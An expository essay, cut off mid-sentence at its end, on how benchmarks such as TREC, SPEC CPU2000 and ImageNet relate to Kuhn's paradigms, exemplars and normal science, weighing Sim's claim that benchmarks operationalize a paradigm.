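# Benchmarks as Instruments That Define and Consolidate Research Communities

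## What a benchmark is, and what Kuhn meant by a paradigm

In computer science, a benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare competing methods. Engineers have used such tests to rank processors, databases, search engines and speech recognisers. Several writers have argued that a benchmark also records what the people who adopt it agree on, draws them together and steers them towards some questions and away from others. Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003) made an early version of this argument for software engineering in *Using benchmarking to advance research*. They took their framework from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a book about how scientific communities come to agree and what happens when their agreement breaks down.

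A test for search engines shows how a benchmark works in practice. From 1992 to 1999 the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) ran a task called "ad hoc retrieval". Prechelt describes the procedure in *Benchmarking*, a lecture for students at the Freie Universität Berlin. The organisers gave all participants the same collection of news articles (740,000 in 1992, about 1.5 million by 1998) and 50 topics, which changed each year. Dozens of groups from universities and companies ran the topics through their systems and submitted ranked lists of documents. The organisers scored each list by its precision, the fraction of retrieved documents that were relevant, and its recall, the fraction of relevant documents that were retrieved. The results were available by the time of the conference, where the groups explained how they had obtained them.

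Calculating recall requires a count of all the relevant documents, but nobody can read 1.5 million articles fifty times. So the organisers merged the 100 top-ranked documents from each of several systems into a pool, and human assessors judged only those. In Prechelt's example from 1999, 71 systems supplied 7,100 results, which contained 1,736 different documents, and the assessors judged 94 of them relevant. A system that returned 100 documents, 40 of them among those 94, would then have a precision of 40% and a recall of about 43%. Any relevant document outside the pool counted as irrelevant, which put a system at a disadvantage if it had not contributed to the pool and found documents the others missed. Using the benchmark meant accepting someone else's decision that this method was good enough.

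### The parts of a benchmark

Sim defines a benchmark most briefly in *Benchmarking*, the slides of a talk to researchers who study how software changes over time. A benchmark is a standard test, or set of tests, for comparing alternatives. It has three parts: a motivating comparison, a task sample and one or more performance measures. It is a standard because a community accepts it. Sim based this definition partly on her own experience of building benchmarks and partly on what successful ones, including TREC's ad hoc task, had in common.

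The motivating comparison is the comparison people want to make and their reason for making it. For TREC, on Sim's reading, it was to assess retrieval systems for an experienced searcher making one-off searches. For TPC-A, it was to rate database systems on cost effectiveness where users update records heavily. Both descriptions include a user, which matters because the same search engines might deserve a different ranking if the searcher were a ten-year-old.

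The task sample is the set of concrete problems that stand in for the wider class users care about. Sim calls it the most controversial part of benchmark design, and SPEC CPU2000, a processor test that a consortium of hardware and software vendors put together from real programs, shows why. According to Prechelt, the consortium favoured programs that had many users, worked the hardware hard and differed from the others in the set. It counted it against a program if it was hard to get running on other machines or spent too much time on input and output. The consortium had to weigh these criteria against one another, with no formal rule for deciding, for example, how much variety to give up for popularity.

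A performance measure turns the results into a judgement of fitness for purpose. Sim treats performance as a relation between a technology and a task rather than a property of the technology alone. People or machines can do the measuring, and the result can be a number or a judgement in words. In *Test Benchmarks*, Runeson, Skoglund and Engström illustrate the difference between ranking and fitness with children who compare their heights. The tallest child may still be too short to reach the cookies on the top shelf.

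Even where everyone wants a single number, the way of computing it carries a view about what is good. SPEC CPU2000 expresses a machine's speed on each program as a ratio r to the speed of a reference machine, a 300 MHz Sun Ultra 5, whose performance SPEC set at 100. The overall score S is the geometric mean of the ratios on all n programs:

S = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a benchmark has only two programs. Machine A scores 100 on one and 200 on the other, while machine B scores 145 on both. An ordinary average puts A ahead, by 150 to 145. The geometric mean puts B ahead, by 145 to about 141, because it favors even performance across the programs. Both averages are valid, but a buyer who runs only the second program should disregard them and choose machine A.

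Acceptance is the only part of the definition that nobody can find by inspecting the test. If two research groups published collections of problems with equally careful scoring rules, and a field adopted one and ignored the other, only the adopted one would be a benchmark in Sim's sense. A test can therefore become a benchmark, or stop being one, even if the test itself stays the same.

### What the definition leaves out

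Sim excludes four things that people might take for benchmarks. The first is an evaluation that one person or laboratory designed. It may be excellent, and it may become a benchmark, but so far only its designers are committed to it. If a rival group loses on it, they can fairly say they were trying to do something else.

A baseline, the fixed point that any comparison needs, is not a benchmark either. The SPEC score uses the Sun Ultra 5 as its baseline, but that machine alone does not determine which programs to run or how to combine the timings.

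A case study that researchers reuse comes closer to being a benchmark. Suppose that several groups try out their tools on the same open-source drawing program and write up what they found. They can then discuss each other's work in some detail, but they have no agreed way of saying whose tool did better. Sim allows that such a case may be a *proto-benchmark*. Hasselbring (2021), in *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research*, adopts her components and adds that a proto-benchmark usually lacks the performance measure. The term also covers a test that has a measure but that the field at large has not taken up. Sim, Holt and Easterbrook (2002), in *On using a benchmark to evaluate C++ extractors*, called their test suite for programs that pull facts out of C++ source code a "prototype benchmark".

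The controlled experiment is the exclusion that needs the most explaining, because a benchmark looks so much like one. Everybody gets the same tasks, anybody can repeat the run, and the results are directly comparable. But Sim points out that people who run benchmarks usually test no hypothesis and leave key factors uncontrolled. For example, Prechelt shows his students some SPEC results for machines with nearly the same clock speed, around 500 MHz. One has eight times as much first-level cache (fast memory close to the processor) as the others, and the machines differ in their third-level cache too. The scores show which machine is faster, but not how much of the difference comes from which cache, since both changed at once and other parts of the machines may well have differed too.

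*Testing Heuristics* attacks the habit of racing algorithms against each other and proposes controlled experiments instead. A researcher who suspects that an algorithm does well because the problems have a certain feature should build problems with and without that feature and see whether performance changes. Such an experiment can explain why the algorithm does well, while a race mostly shows which algorithm performs best. Sim concedes that benchmarking is unsuitable for building explanatory theories. She places it between experiments, with which it shares replication and direct comparison, and case studies, with which it shares limited control over the setting and some room for open-ended questions.

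Tichy (1998), in *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?*, draws the line differently and recommends benchmarks as a cheap way of doing experiments. He also defines a benchmark more simply, as "a task domain sample executed by a computer or by a human and computer", with well-defined performance measurements taken during execution. He treats comparison as a use of benchmarks rather than part of the definition, and he doesn't require acceptance, so a test that one laboratory has just written would qualify.

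The two definitions differ largely because Tichy and Sim had different concerns. Tichy thought that computer scientists published too many claims without checking them. He and his coauthors had classified 400 papers, and in a random sample of what the Association for Computing Machinery published in 1993, 40% of the papers whose claims needed empirical support offered none. The figure was 50% in software journals and 15% in a journal of optical engineering. Someone with that concern wants tests that a sceptic can rerun, whether or not the field has adopted them. Sim was asking why some research areas take off after a test appears, and who uses the test matters a great deal to that question. Tichy did notice the social side, though. He thought a benchmark's composition, meaning the choice of tasks, was its weakest part because it was the most subjective, and he observed that people always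 debate it hotly. A sceptic can check everything else if the designers document it well.

Industry's usage is closer to Sim's. Hasselbring reports that SPEC and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (the body behind TPC-A) define a benchmark as a standard tool for the competitive evaluation of systems, and a standard is something that more than one party recognises.

Sim's definition suits any inquiry into what benchmarks do to communities, but it limits what such an inquiry can test. If a test counts as a benchmark only once a community has accepted it, then the statement that benchmarks occur where communities agree is true by definition, and historical evidence cannot support or refute it. The claims that can turn out false are about whether agreement existed before the test or grew out of using it, and what the researchers did differently afterwards.

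### Kuhn's vocabulary, with light as the example

Kuhn also began with a question about agreement. He had trained as a theoretical physicist before turning to the history of science, and he spent the academic year 1958–59 at a research centre among mostly social scientists. He was struck by how many open disagreements they had about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers, yet they seldom fought over such questions in their daily work. He traced the difference to something natural scientists shared, which he called a paradigm. He first defined paradigms as universally recognised achievements that, for a time, supply a community with model problems and solutions. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

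Physical optics, the study of what light is and how it behaves, was one of Kuhn's own examples and illustrates all of his main terms. Until the end of the seventeenth century, students of light belonged to competing schools. One held that light consisted of particles coming off material bodies. Another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third thought that the medium interacted with something the eye gave off. Each school stressed the phenomena that its own theory explained best, and either made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. With no common beliefs to take for granted, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and he wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. This is a *pre-paradigmatic* period. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton later drew on their discoveries,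 but he thought that what they produced together was "something less than science" because their work did not accumulate.

Newton's *Opticks* of 1704 gave optics its first *paradigm*. It taught that light consists of material corpuscles, and for most of the eighteenth century nearly everyone who worked on light started from that view. A newcomer could learn the basics from a textbook and begin where the textbook stopped. The theory even guided the choice of experiments, as physicists looked for the pressure that light particles ought to exert when they strike a solid body. Early wave theorists, such as Christiaan Huygens in the seventeenth century, had not looked for this pressure because they did not think light was made of particles.

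Kuhn called research of this kind, which builds on an accepted achievement without questioning it, *normal science*. He described much of it as mopping up. Scientists measure facts that matter under the paradigm more precisely, look for new ways to compare theory with observation, and work out what the theory left vague. One of his examples comes from the mid-nineteenth century, when physicists had come to accept that light is a wave. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to show that light travels faster in air than in water, as the wave theory required. The result was important, but it probably surprised few of his colleagues.

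The problems of normal science are *puzzles*, and Kuhn meant the comparison with jigsaws literally. A puzzle has a solution, and the solver knows it has one. A jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes doesn't test skill. Achieving a lasting peace isn't a puzzle either, however much we want it, because it may have no solution. A puzzle also has rules. A child who arranges the pieces as abstract shapes hasn't done the jigsaw, even if the result is prettier than the picture on the box. Similarly, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it assigns to the lines of a spectrum are wavelengths. If he fails, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing.

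Kuhn recognized that a community with a paradigm tends to admit only the problems that the paradigm makes solvable, and that it may ignore questions that matter to society because nobody can state them in the available terms. He thought the narrow focus was worth this drawback because it pushes scientists into a depth of detail that they would never reach otherwise. The narrow focus also helps explain why normal science seems to advance so quickly, because its practitioners pick problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

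An *anomaly* is a violation of expectation, so there can't be one without a paradigm to set the expectation. For Newton's followers, the anomalies were diffraction and polarisation. Light that passes a sharp edge spreads a little way into the shadow and forms bright and dark fringes there, and light that has gone through certain crystals behaves as though it had sides. Corpuscular theorists had explanations, such as forces that act on the particles near an edge, but these grew more elaborate as the measurements improved. When scientists repeatedly fail to make an anomaly fit the paradigm, a *crisis* may follow, in which they begin to doubt the paradigm as well as their own skill. How well "crisis" describes optics around 1815 is debatable, because some of the best physicists in Paris were still extending the corpuscular theory with some success.

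A rival theory displaced the corpuscular theory. Thomas Young in England and Augustin Fresnel in France treated light as a wave, and Fresnel worked out the fringes mathematically. Siméon-Denis Poisson, who preferred corpuscles, argued against Fresnel's theory by showing that it predicted a bright spot in the middle of a small round disc's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Within a couple of decades, the textbooks taught the wave theory. This is a *revolution* in Kuhn's sense, the replacement of one paradigm by another that is incompatible with it. He held that only competition between parts of the scientific community brings one about. He thought evidence helps decide the outcome but does not decide it alone. According to *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, his account also includes the psychology of conversion and the sociology of the community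 among the deciding forces.

The wave theory was later replaced too. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and the energy of each electron depends on the light's colour, not its brightness. This is hard to explain if light is a wave that delivers its energy evenly. Early in the twentieth century, Max Planck, Albert Einstein and others developed the idea of the photon, which has some properties of a wave and some of a particle, and this gave researchers a new set of puzzles.

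Kuhn warned in his preface that dividing a field's history into periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic". He wrote that the early schools had something much like paradigms of their own, and that having a paradigm was not quite enough to make a field mature. He also left open which parts of social science had acquired one.

### Two senses of "paradigm"

In the story of light, "paradigm" has already meant a book by Newton, a theory of what light is, a set of rules for acceptable instruments and a stock of standard problems. Readers noticed that the word had several meanings. *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* compares reading Kuhn's book to taking a Rorschach test, and quotes his 1969 remark that he sometimes found it hard to believe the people discussing it had all read the same work.

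The most lasting criticism came from Margaret Masterman, a British philosopher who also worked on machine translation. In 1965 she took part in a meeting of philosophers of science at Bedford College in London. The organisers had planned a debate between Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos, but the papers concentrated on Kuhn's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In her essay for the resulting volume, published in 1970, Masterman counted at least twenty-one different uses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. She was on Kuhn's side, though, and argued that the most important use was for something concrete that people can work with, such as a trick, a device or a solved problem. She thought this was what got a science going, and that it could guide people before they had any developed theory.

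Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript to the second edition. *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*, a study guide, lists the charges he addressed: that "paradigm" was unclear, that his view was relativistic, and that he confused describing science with prescribing to it. The guide notes that he gave most of his space to the first charge. He distinguished two senses of "paradigm". In the wide sense, it is "the entire constellation of beliefs, values, techniques, and so on" that the members of a community share. In the narrow sense, it is one element of that constellation, the concrete puzzle-solutions that scientists use as models and that can replace explicit rules.

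Kuhn proposed a new name for the wide sense of "paradigm", the *disciplinary matrix*. It is "disciplinary" because the practitioners of a discipline share it, and a "matrix" because it has ordered parts of different kinds. He discussed four, which I illustrate with roughly what a wave theorist of the 1840s would have held. The first consists of formulas that everyone uses without argument, such as the law for how light bends when it enters glass. The second consists of beliefs about what the world contains, such as the belief that light is a vibration in an all-pervading ether. The third consists of values, such as a preference for accurate predictions and simple theories. The fourth consists of *exemplars*, Kuhn's name for paradigms in the narrow sense.

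An exemplar is a problem together with its solution, and students learn from it by working through it. Kuhn took his own illustrations from mechanics, but Young's two slits will do as well. Light of wavelength λ passes through two narrow slits a distance d apart and falls on a distant screen. At an angle θ from straight ahead, the light from one slit has travelled further than the light from the other by d sin θ. Where the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, crest meets crest and the screen is bright:

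d sin θ = mλ, with m = 0, 1, 2, …

Halfway between those directions, crest meets trough and the screen is dark. A student who has worked through this problem once can look at the colours of a soap film, where light reflects from the front and rear surfaces, and see that the task is again to find the two paths and compare their lengths. The student has learned to see the two situations as alike, which is more than applying a rule, because the formula for the film is different. Kuhn thought that scientists acquire much of their knowledge in this form. He called the exemplar "the most novel and least understood aspect of this book".

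The first edition already contained the reason the narrow sense deserves its own name. Kuhn wrote that scientists can agree that Newton or Maxwell permanently solved a group of problems and still disagree, perhaps without noticing, about what makes the solution a good one. He borrowed a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that people use the word "game" without trouble although no list of features fits all games and only games. A research tradition can similarly be held together by the resemblance of new problems to solved ones, and its members may never write down the rules they follow.

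A community can have one kind of agreement without the other. Its members might build on a shared solved problem for years while disagreeing about the theory behind it, or they might share values, worries and much of their picture of the world without having a solved problem that anyone could copy. Saying that a field of the second sort "has no paradigm" is ambiguous. It could mean that the field lacks a solved problem to copy or that it lacks shared commitments, and the two call for different remedies. In his postscript, Kuhn granted that the schools of a pre-paradigmatic period share the kinds of thing he had been calling a paradigm. He now said that when a field matures, the nature of its paradigm changes, and it begins to support puzzle-solving.

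In 1969 Kuhn also corrected a circularity in his definitions. He had defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. His solution was to identify the community first, from who attends which conferences, who sends drafts to whom and who cites whom, and only then to ask what its members have in common.

Sim also uses the word "exemplar", but not in Kuhn's sense. In her slides, an exemplar is a motivating comparison plus a task sample, to which researchers can add performance measures later. It is a problem that people have agreed to work on and that perhaps nobody has solved yet. Kuhn's exemplar includes the solution, and everyone learns from that solution. From here on, this report uses "exemplar" only in Kuhn's sense and calls Sim's kind a "proto-benchmark".

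## The claim that a benchmark puts a paradigm into practice

Sim and colleagues wanted to explain why, in several areas of computer science, rapid technical progress and community building often accompanied the creation and wide use of a benchmark. In speech recognition, groups tested competing models on common databases, and Sim quotes Raj Reddy's recollection that successful ideas then appeared in other groups' systems within a few months. Sim held that these benefits come from the process of benchmarking rather than from the finished test. Sharing data saves money and competition motivates people, but this does little to explain why the process matters, so she turned to Kuhn to explain the rest.

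Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientific progress consists of technical facts plus a community's consensus on them.
2. A community creates its paradigm by consensus.
3. A community that builds a benchmark has to include some things and leave others out, and in doing so it states what it values.
4. Therefore a benchmark "operationalizes a paradigm", which means that it turns an abstract concept into a concrete guide for action.

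Sim called this theory preliminary in the grant abstract *Better Science Through Benchmarking* and planned to collect data to validate it. That caution was lost as the idea spread. Hasselbring's *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* cites the 2003 paper for the unqualified statement that having a benchmark indicates a discipline's maturity.

### Facts, consensus and which comes first

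Sim writes progress as the sum of facts and consensus. This is plausible if it means that a field needs both, but it can't be a literal sum, because a large supply of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. The early students of light made real discoveries, but each started again from the foundations. Gregor Mendel published his ratios for inheritance in peas in 1866, and almost nobody took them up until 1900. On Sim's account, the study of heredity made no progress in 1866, which is a fair description of the field, though not of Mendel's own work.

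The weak spot is the word "facts". A community can find out whether it has a consensus by asking its members, but their answers don't show whether what they agree on is true.

The premise that consensus creates a paradigm is more doubtful, because in Kuhn's account the paradigm comes first and consensus follows. His best example is electricity, which he discusses in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his book. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group started from attraction and friction and put off the study of conduction. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and several of its members had the idea of bottling it. This led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge, which at least two people developed independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin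 Franklin then explained how the jar worked. Kuhn considered this explanation the most effective of the arguments that made Franklin's theory a paradigm, even though the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The rival schools then faded. Franklin wrote that Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

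In Kuhn's account, an achievement comes first, then people commit themselves to it, and their commitment produces the consensus. If he is right, a field that hopes to acquire a paradigm by first agreeing on something has the steps in the wrong order.

Sim has a possible defence in the grant abstract, where she says that benchmarks and paradigms both emerge through a consensus on technical results and on how people should conduct themselves. If the results are part of what people agree on, something like Franklin's explanation can come before the agreement. Kuhn could probably have accepted this version. But it makes consensus the last step in forming a paradigm, so it gives no reason to think that consensus would be enough without the achievement.

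It is also unclear whether the theory covers software engineering. Kuhn's book is about the natural sciences, as a Routledge guide for its readers points out. He observed that specialist journals and societies usually appear when a natural science receives its first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet a social need. Software engineers may have conferences and a sense of community simply because people want software. A thriving community is therefore weaker evidence of a paradigm in software engineering than it would be in chemistry.

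### What a scoring rule values

Sim reports that discussions about what to include in a benchmark tend to be emotional. The scoring rule is a better test of her premise about values than the choice of tasks, because disagreement over tasks is expected, while the scoring rule looks like a technicality.

Machine A scored 100 and 200 on two programs, and machine B scored 145 on both. B ranked higher by the geometric mean, which SPEC CPU2000 used, but A ranked higher by the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average.

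An engineer could reply that values have nothing to do with this choice. Each score is a ratio: the reference machine's time on a program, divided by the tested machine's time t, multiplied by 100. When we divide A's overall score by B's, the reference machine's times cancel:

S(A) / S(B) = [ (t(B,1) / t(A,1)) × … × (t(B,n) / t(A,n)) ]^(1/n)

With the arithmetic mean they don't cancel. Suppose SPEC had picked a reference machine that was twice as fast on the second program. Every machine's score on that program would halve, giving A 100 and 100 and B 145 and 72.5. The arithmetic mean would now rank B first, by 108.75 to 100, although neither machine had changed. The geometric mean gives B the same lead of about 2.5% with either reference machine, which is a good technical reason to use it.

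The rule still favours some buyers over others. Under the geometric mean, doubling the speed on any one program raises the overall score by the same factor, however long the program runs. Suppose a buyer wants to run both programs once, and the programs take 100 and 400 seconds on the original reference machine. A finishes both in 300 seconds and B in about 345, yet SPEC's rule ranks B higher. Sim is right that the rule carries values, but "statement of values" is a little too strong, because a statement is intended and the rule would favour some buyers whether or not the committee meant it to.

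SPEC also shows that a community can avoid some of these choices. Prechelt describes four ways of running the suite, which combine basic or aggressive compiler settings with a measure of either speed on a single task or throughput on several. People who disagree about which of these matters can each use the results they care about. Prechelt thinks vendors don't push for the programs that suit their own machines, partly because the engineers involved respect technical merit and partly because the suite is too complex for anyone to predict which program would help their company's next processor. If he is right, the vendors find it easier to agree because they can't tell who will gain.

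SPEC is better evidence for the premise about values than for the conclusion about paradigms. Prechelt, who otherwise follows Sim, says that only a scientific benchmark puts a research paradigm into practice, while a commercial one such as SPEC's reflects "a mainstream".

### From shared values to a paradigm

If all three premises are true, a benchmark expresses some of what a community agrees on. Sim's conclusion also requires that these points of agreement belong to the community's paradigm. That doesn't follow, because people with rival paradigms can agree on a test. In 1819 the Academy of Sciences in Paris gave Fresnel its prize for the best account of diffraction, although three of the five judges preferred the particle theory of light to the wave theory. These judges could agree with Fresnel that a good theory should predict the diffraction fringes while disagreeing with him about what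 light was.

Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, gives evaluation a smaller role. He thinks a paradigm must include a way to judge the quality of new results, along with other things. He classed artificial intelligence as a pre-paradigm field, although his book reviews evaluation methods then in use for face detection and image segmentation. Having such methods evidently wasn't enough for him, but the example is weaker evidence because he also thought the methods were poor.

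Information retrieval offers Sim some support, because people in that field apply the word "paradigm" to the evaluation method itself. NIST, the American standards institute that organises TREC, calls the established way of building test collections for search the "Cranfield paradigm". This support may be weak, since computer scientists use the word freely. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) examines Robert Floyd's earlier borrowing of "paradigm" from Kuhn to describe styles of programming, and stresses that Kuhn thought it rare for two paradigms to coexist peacefully.

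Several benchmarks often coexist in one field. According to *Evaluatology*, widely recognised processor suites can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same processor. Engineers run several suites and compare the results. If each suite embodied a paradigm, we would expect engineers to divide into opposing schools, as students of optics did before Newton. A benchmark is easier to understand as expressing one part of what a community shares, a part that can vary considerably while the rest stays the same.

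### Benchmarks and exemplars

A benchmark may correspond to a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, the exemplar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its section on the concept of a paradigm, lists three functions of an exemplar: suggesting new puzzles, suggesting ways to solve them, and setting the standard for judging proposed solutions. A benchmark supplies puzzles in its task sample and a standard in its performance measure, but it doesn't suggest ways to solve the puzzles.

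That gap comes from the most basic difference between the two, which is that Kuhn's exemplars are solved problems and the tasks in a benchmark are waiting for a solution. ImageNet, for example, is a database of over 14 million photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of an annual competition in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Online workers had labelled every picture, and those labels could be called solutions, but a student who sees a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer" learns nothing about how to write a program that would produce the label. Working through Young's two slits, by contrast, teaches a student a method that can be tried on a soap film.

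The tasks in a benchmark are much closer to what Kuhn called puzzles. An ImageNet picture has a solution, as a jigsaw does, because people have already agreed on its label. Prechelt lists solvability among the qualities of a good benchmark, because the systems under test must be able to succeed. In Kuhn's scheme, then, a benchmark belongs among the problems of normal science rather than among the models from which scientists learn to solve them.

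Exemplars also teach without explicit rules. By studying cases, scientists learn which problems resemble each other. Kindi explains in *Paradigm* that Kuhn could not find the shared rules that would normally be expected to account for agreement among scientists. A benchmark needs explicit rules, because two laboratories can compare their scores only if they follow the same ones. In ImageNet, for example, the program names five classes for each picture, and its answer counts as correct if one of them is the official label.

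Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, show what this rule misses. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", a program that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier fails, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street. Anyone who has learned from examples what dogs and streets look like can see that the second set of guesses is better.

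The contrast between a paradigm and a benchmark's written rules is not so sharp. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, argues that paradigms do set rules, and that people build a tradition by following them. The written rules of a benchmark are also never quite complete. SPEC holds "benchathons", meetings lasting several days where engineers try to get all the programs running on all the machines, and it permits small differences in the source code within limits. A newcomer presumably learns some of this from people who have done it before. Sim could also use the contrast to defend her claim. She counts implicit rules of conduct as part of a paradigm, and writing them down is one way to put the paradigm into practice. That defence is reasonable, but it requires giving up the idea that a benchmark is an exemplar.

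The remaining difference is in how a paradigm and a benchmark win followers. Franklin's theory won them by explaining a device that had puzzled everyone. A consortium can put a benchmark together in a series of meetings, as SPEC did, but it can't make other people care about the benchmark that way. ImageNet had some trouble attracting interest at first, as Dotan and Milli (2020) relate in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. For its first two years, the competition ran as a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC, a better established contest. Jia Deng, the lead author of the paper that introduced the database, remembered people asking why anyone would try to recognize thousands of objects when programs couldn't recognize even one well. Attitudes changed after the 2012 competition.

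### Was the exemplar ImageNet or AlexNet?

Nobody entered a deep learning system, meaning a neural network with many layers, in the ImageNet challenge in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those two years was 25.8%. The only such entry in 2012, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4% and beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points, or about eleven by Freiesleben and Zezulka's count. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning, and by 2015 the best error rate was 3.57%. If 2012 gave computer vision a new exemplar in Kuhn's sense, it is not obvious whether the exemplar was the dataset or the network.

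There is a serious case that ImageNet itself helped bring about the shift to deep learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the rise of deep learning as a triumph for benchmarking and gives ImageNet a prominent role. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and 20 September 2012, ten days before AlexNet's ImageNet win. Those victories had far less effect. If winning were enough, the shift should have started earlier, so something about ImageNet must have made AlexNet's victory count for more.

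Size was probably a large part of it. In 2010 PASCAL VOC had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while the ImageNet competition had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. A program that did well on ImageNet looked as if it might do well on almost any picture. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, later said it had been clear to its creators that a really good result on ImageNet meant you could solve image recognition.

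Yet AlexNet fits Kuhn's description of a founding achievement better than ImageNet does. Within two years it drew nearly the whole field away from other methods. It also left work for others to do, since its creators wrote that their results would improve with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. Most importantly, other researchers could copy the design, change the number of layers and see what happened, as a student does with a worked problem. ImageNet had been available for two years before that, but it gave researchers no design to copy.

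AlexNet was the exemplar, and ImageNet's role resembles that of the Leyden jar. Rival electricians could all examine the puzzle the jar posed, and Franklin's success with it persuaded people because they already knew it was hard. Without the jar, he might have had the same theory but a much smaller audience. Schmidhuber's victories suggest that the same might have been true of deep learning without ImageNet.

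Deep learning's success on ImageNet is a problem for Sim. If a benchmark puts a paradigm into practice, then ImageNet, which researchers designed before deep learning became dominant, ought to have embodied the older approach to vision. But deep learning beat the older approach on it by a wide margin. Sim could reply that the paradigm was the broader view that vision research consists of labelling pictures as accurately as possible. The paradigm would then have survived 2012 unchanged, and deep learning would be a very successful advance within normal science. But this reply implies that the largest upheaval in the field's recent history was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense, and it leaves out what the researchers themselves thought had changed.

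### Model-types in the role of paradigms

Dotan and Milli instead locate the paradigm in *model-types*, families of models that extract patterns from data in the same general way. They argue that machine learning research is organised around these families. Deep learning and decision trees are model-types, as are support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing the widest possible boundary between them. Researchers often describe themselves by their model-type, and the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning had at least seven workshops devoted to deep learning alone.

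A researcher's commitment to a model-type starts with what Dotan and Milli also call exemplars, great successes that people take as a sign that the approach will work elsewhere. The commitment then affects which problems researchers choose. For example, deep learning was weak at causal and logical reasoning, so its supporters worked on improving it, although other model-types already did both well. The commitment also narrows the search for solutions, because researchers would rather adjust their favoured model than switch to another. Finally, it changes the resources available to everyone. Once deep learning was popular, Facebook and Google developed free software that made such models easier to build, and Nvidia sold processors aimed at deep learning.

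Much of this is like normal science, where people extend the scope and precision of their paradigm. Dotan and Milli also compare it to the *research programmes* of Imre Lakatos, one of the philosophers at the 1965 meeting in London. A research programme has a core of hypotheses that scientists defend and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. For Newtonians the core was the three laws of motion, and the auxiliaries included the procedures for measuring mass and velocity. When a prediction failed, they could always blame the instruments. When a network fails, supporters of deep learning can similarly change the number of layers or say that it needs more data or computing power, without counting the failure against deep learning.

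Dotan and Milli acknowledge a limit to the comparison. Unlike a paradigm or a research programme, a model-type doesn't contain a theory of what the world is like. Researchers may have hypotheses about which model-type will do best, but the model-type itself isn't a hypothesis. Dotan and Milli therefore ask how central theories were to Kuhn's and Lakatos's concepts, since a similar effect seems to occur in machine learning without them.

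Dotan and Milli's most important claim for the theory of benchmarks is that nobody can compare model-types from a neutral position. They borrow an example from Lakatos. Newton's early optics dealt with refraction, the bending of light, and Huygens's theory with interference. A contest on refraction would favour Newton, and anyone who treated it as decisive would be ranking refraction above interference as a problem. Similarly, one model-type may perform better when there is little data and another when there is a lot. Deep learning usually compares best when data and computing power are plentiful. ImageNet offered data on a new scale and did not penalise heavy use of computing power, so in Dotan and Milli's view it favoured deep learning.

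They conclude that in 2012 the field changed its standard of success as well as its winning method. Before that year, the computing power used in leading results doubled about every two years; afterwards, it doubled about every three and a half months. A field that counted the cost of computing, or objected to mass data collection on privacy grounds, might have judged AlexNet differently. By leaving out both concerns, the field favoured the large companies that could afford the machines.

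This account of 2012 improves on Sim's in explaining how a benchmark could help to overturn an approach, because it treats the standard of success as part of what was changing. But the claim that there was no neutral comparison goes too far. Researchers who had spent years on other methods switched within two years, after losing under rules set before anyone had entered a deep network. They must have shared enough of a standard with the winners to know that they had lost. Later tests also suggest that the victory was not specific to one dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them on a different collection of images called ImageNot, and found similar gains. ImageNot is also a large dataset, however, so this result does not refute Dotan and Milli's point about scale.

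In these accounts, the benchmark has a smaller role than Sim claims. AlexNet supplied the solved problem, and deep learning is the research tradition that grew from it. ImageNet supplied the standard by which people recognised AlexNet's success, which places it among the shared values in Kuhn's disciplinary matrix. This is compatible with Sim's premise about values, but her conclusion would be more accurate if it said that a benchmark puts part of a paradigm into practice.

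### Agreement without validity

Even this weaker conclusion is only about what a community agrees on. Whether the agreement is any good is a question of *validity*, the degree to which a score supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka approach it as psychologists approach intelligence tests. In their view validity belongs to an inference and not to the test, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. They write the general form as

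M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for further assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores alone never justify I, so the researcher has to state A and find evidence for it. If the evidence is poor, the researcher has to settle for a weaker inference.

The most modest inference goes from a model's errors on the test data to the errors it would make on new data of the same kind. For a model f, the measured error is the average over the n items in the test:

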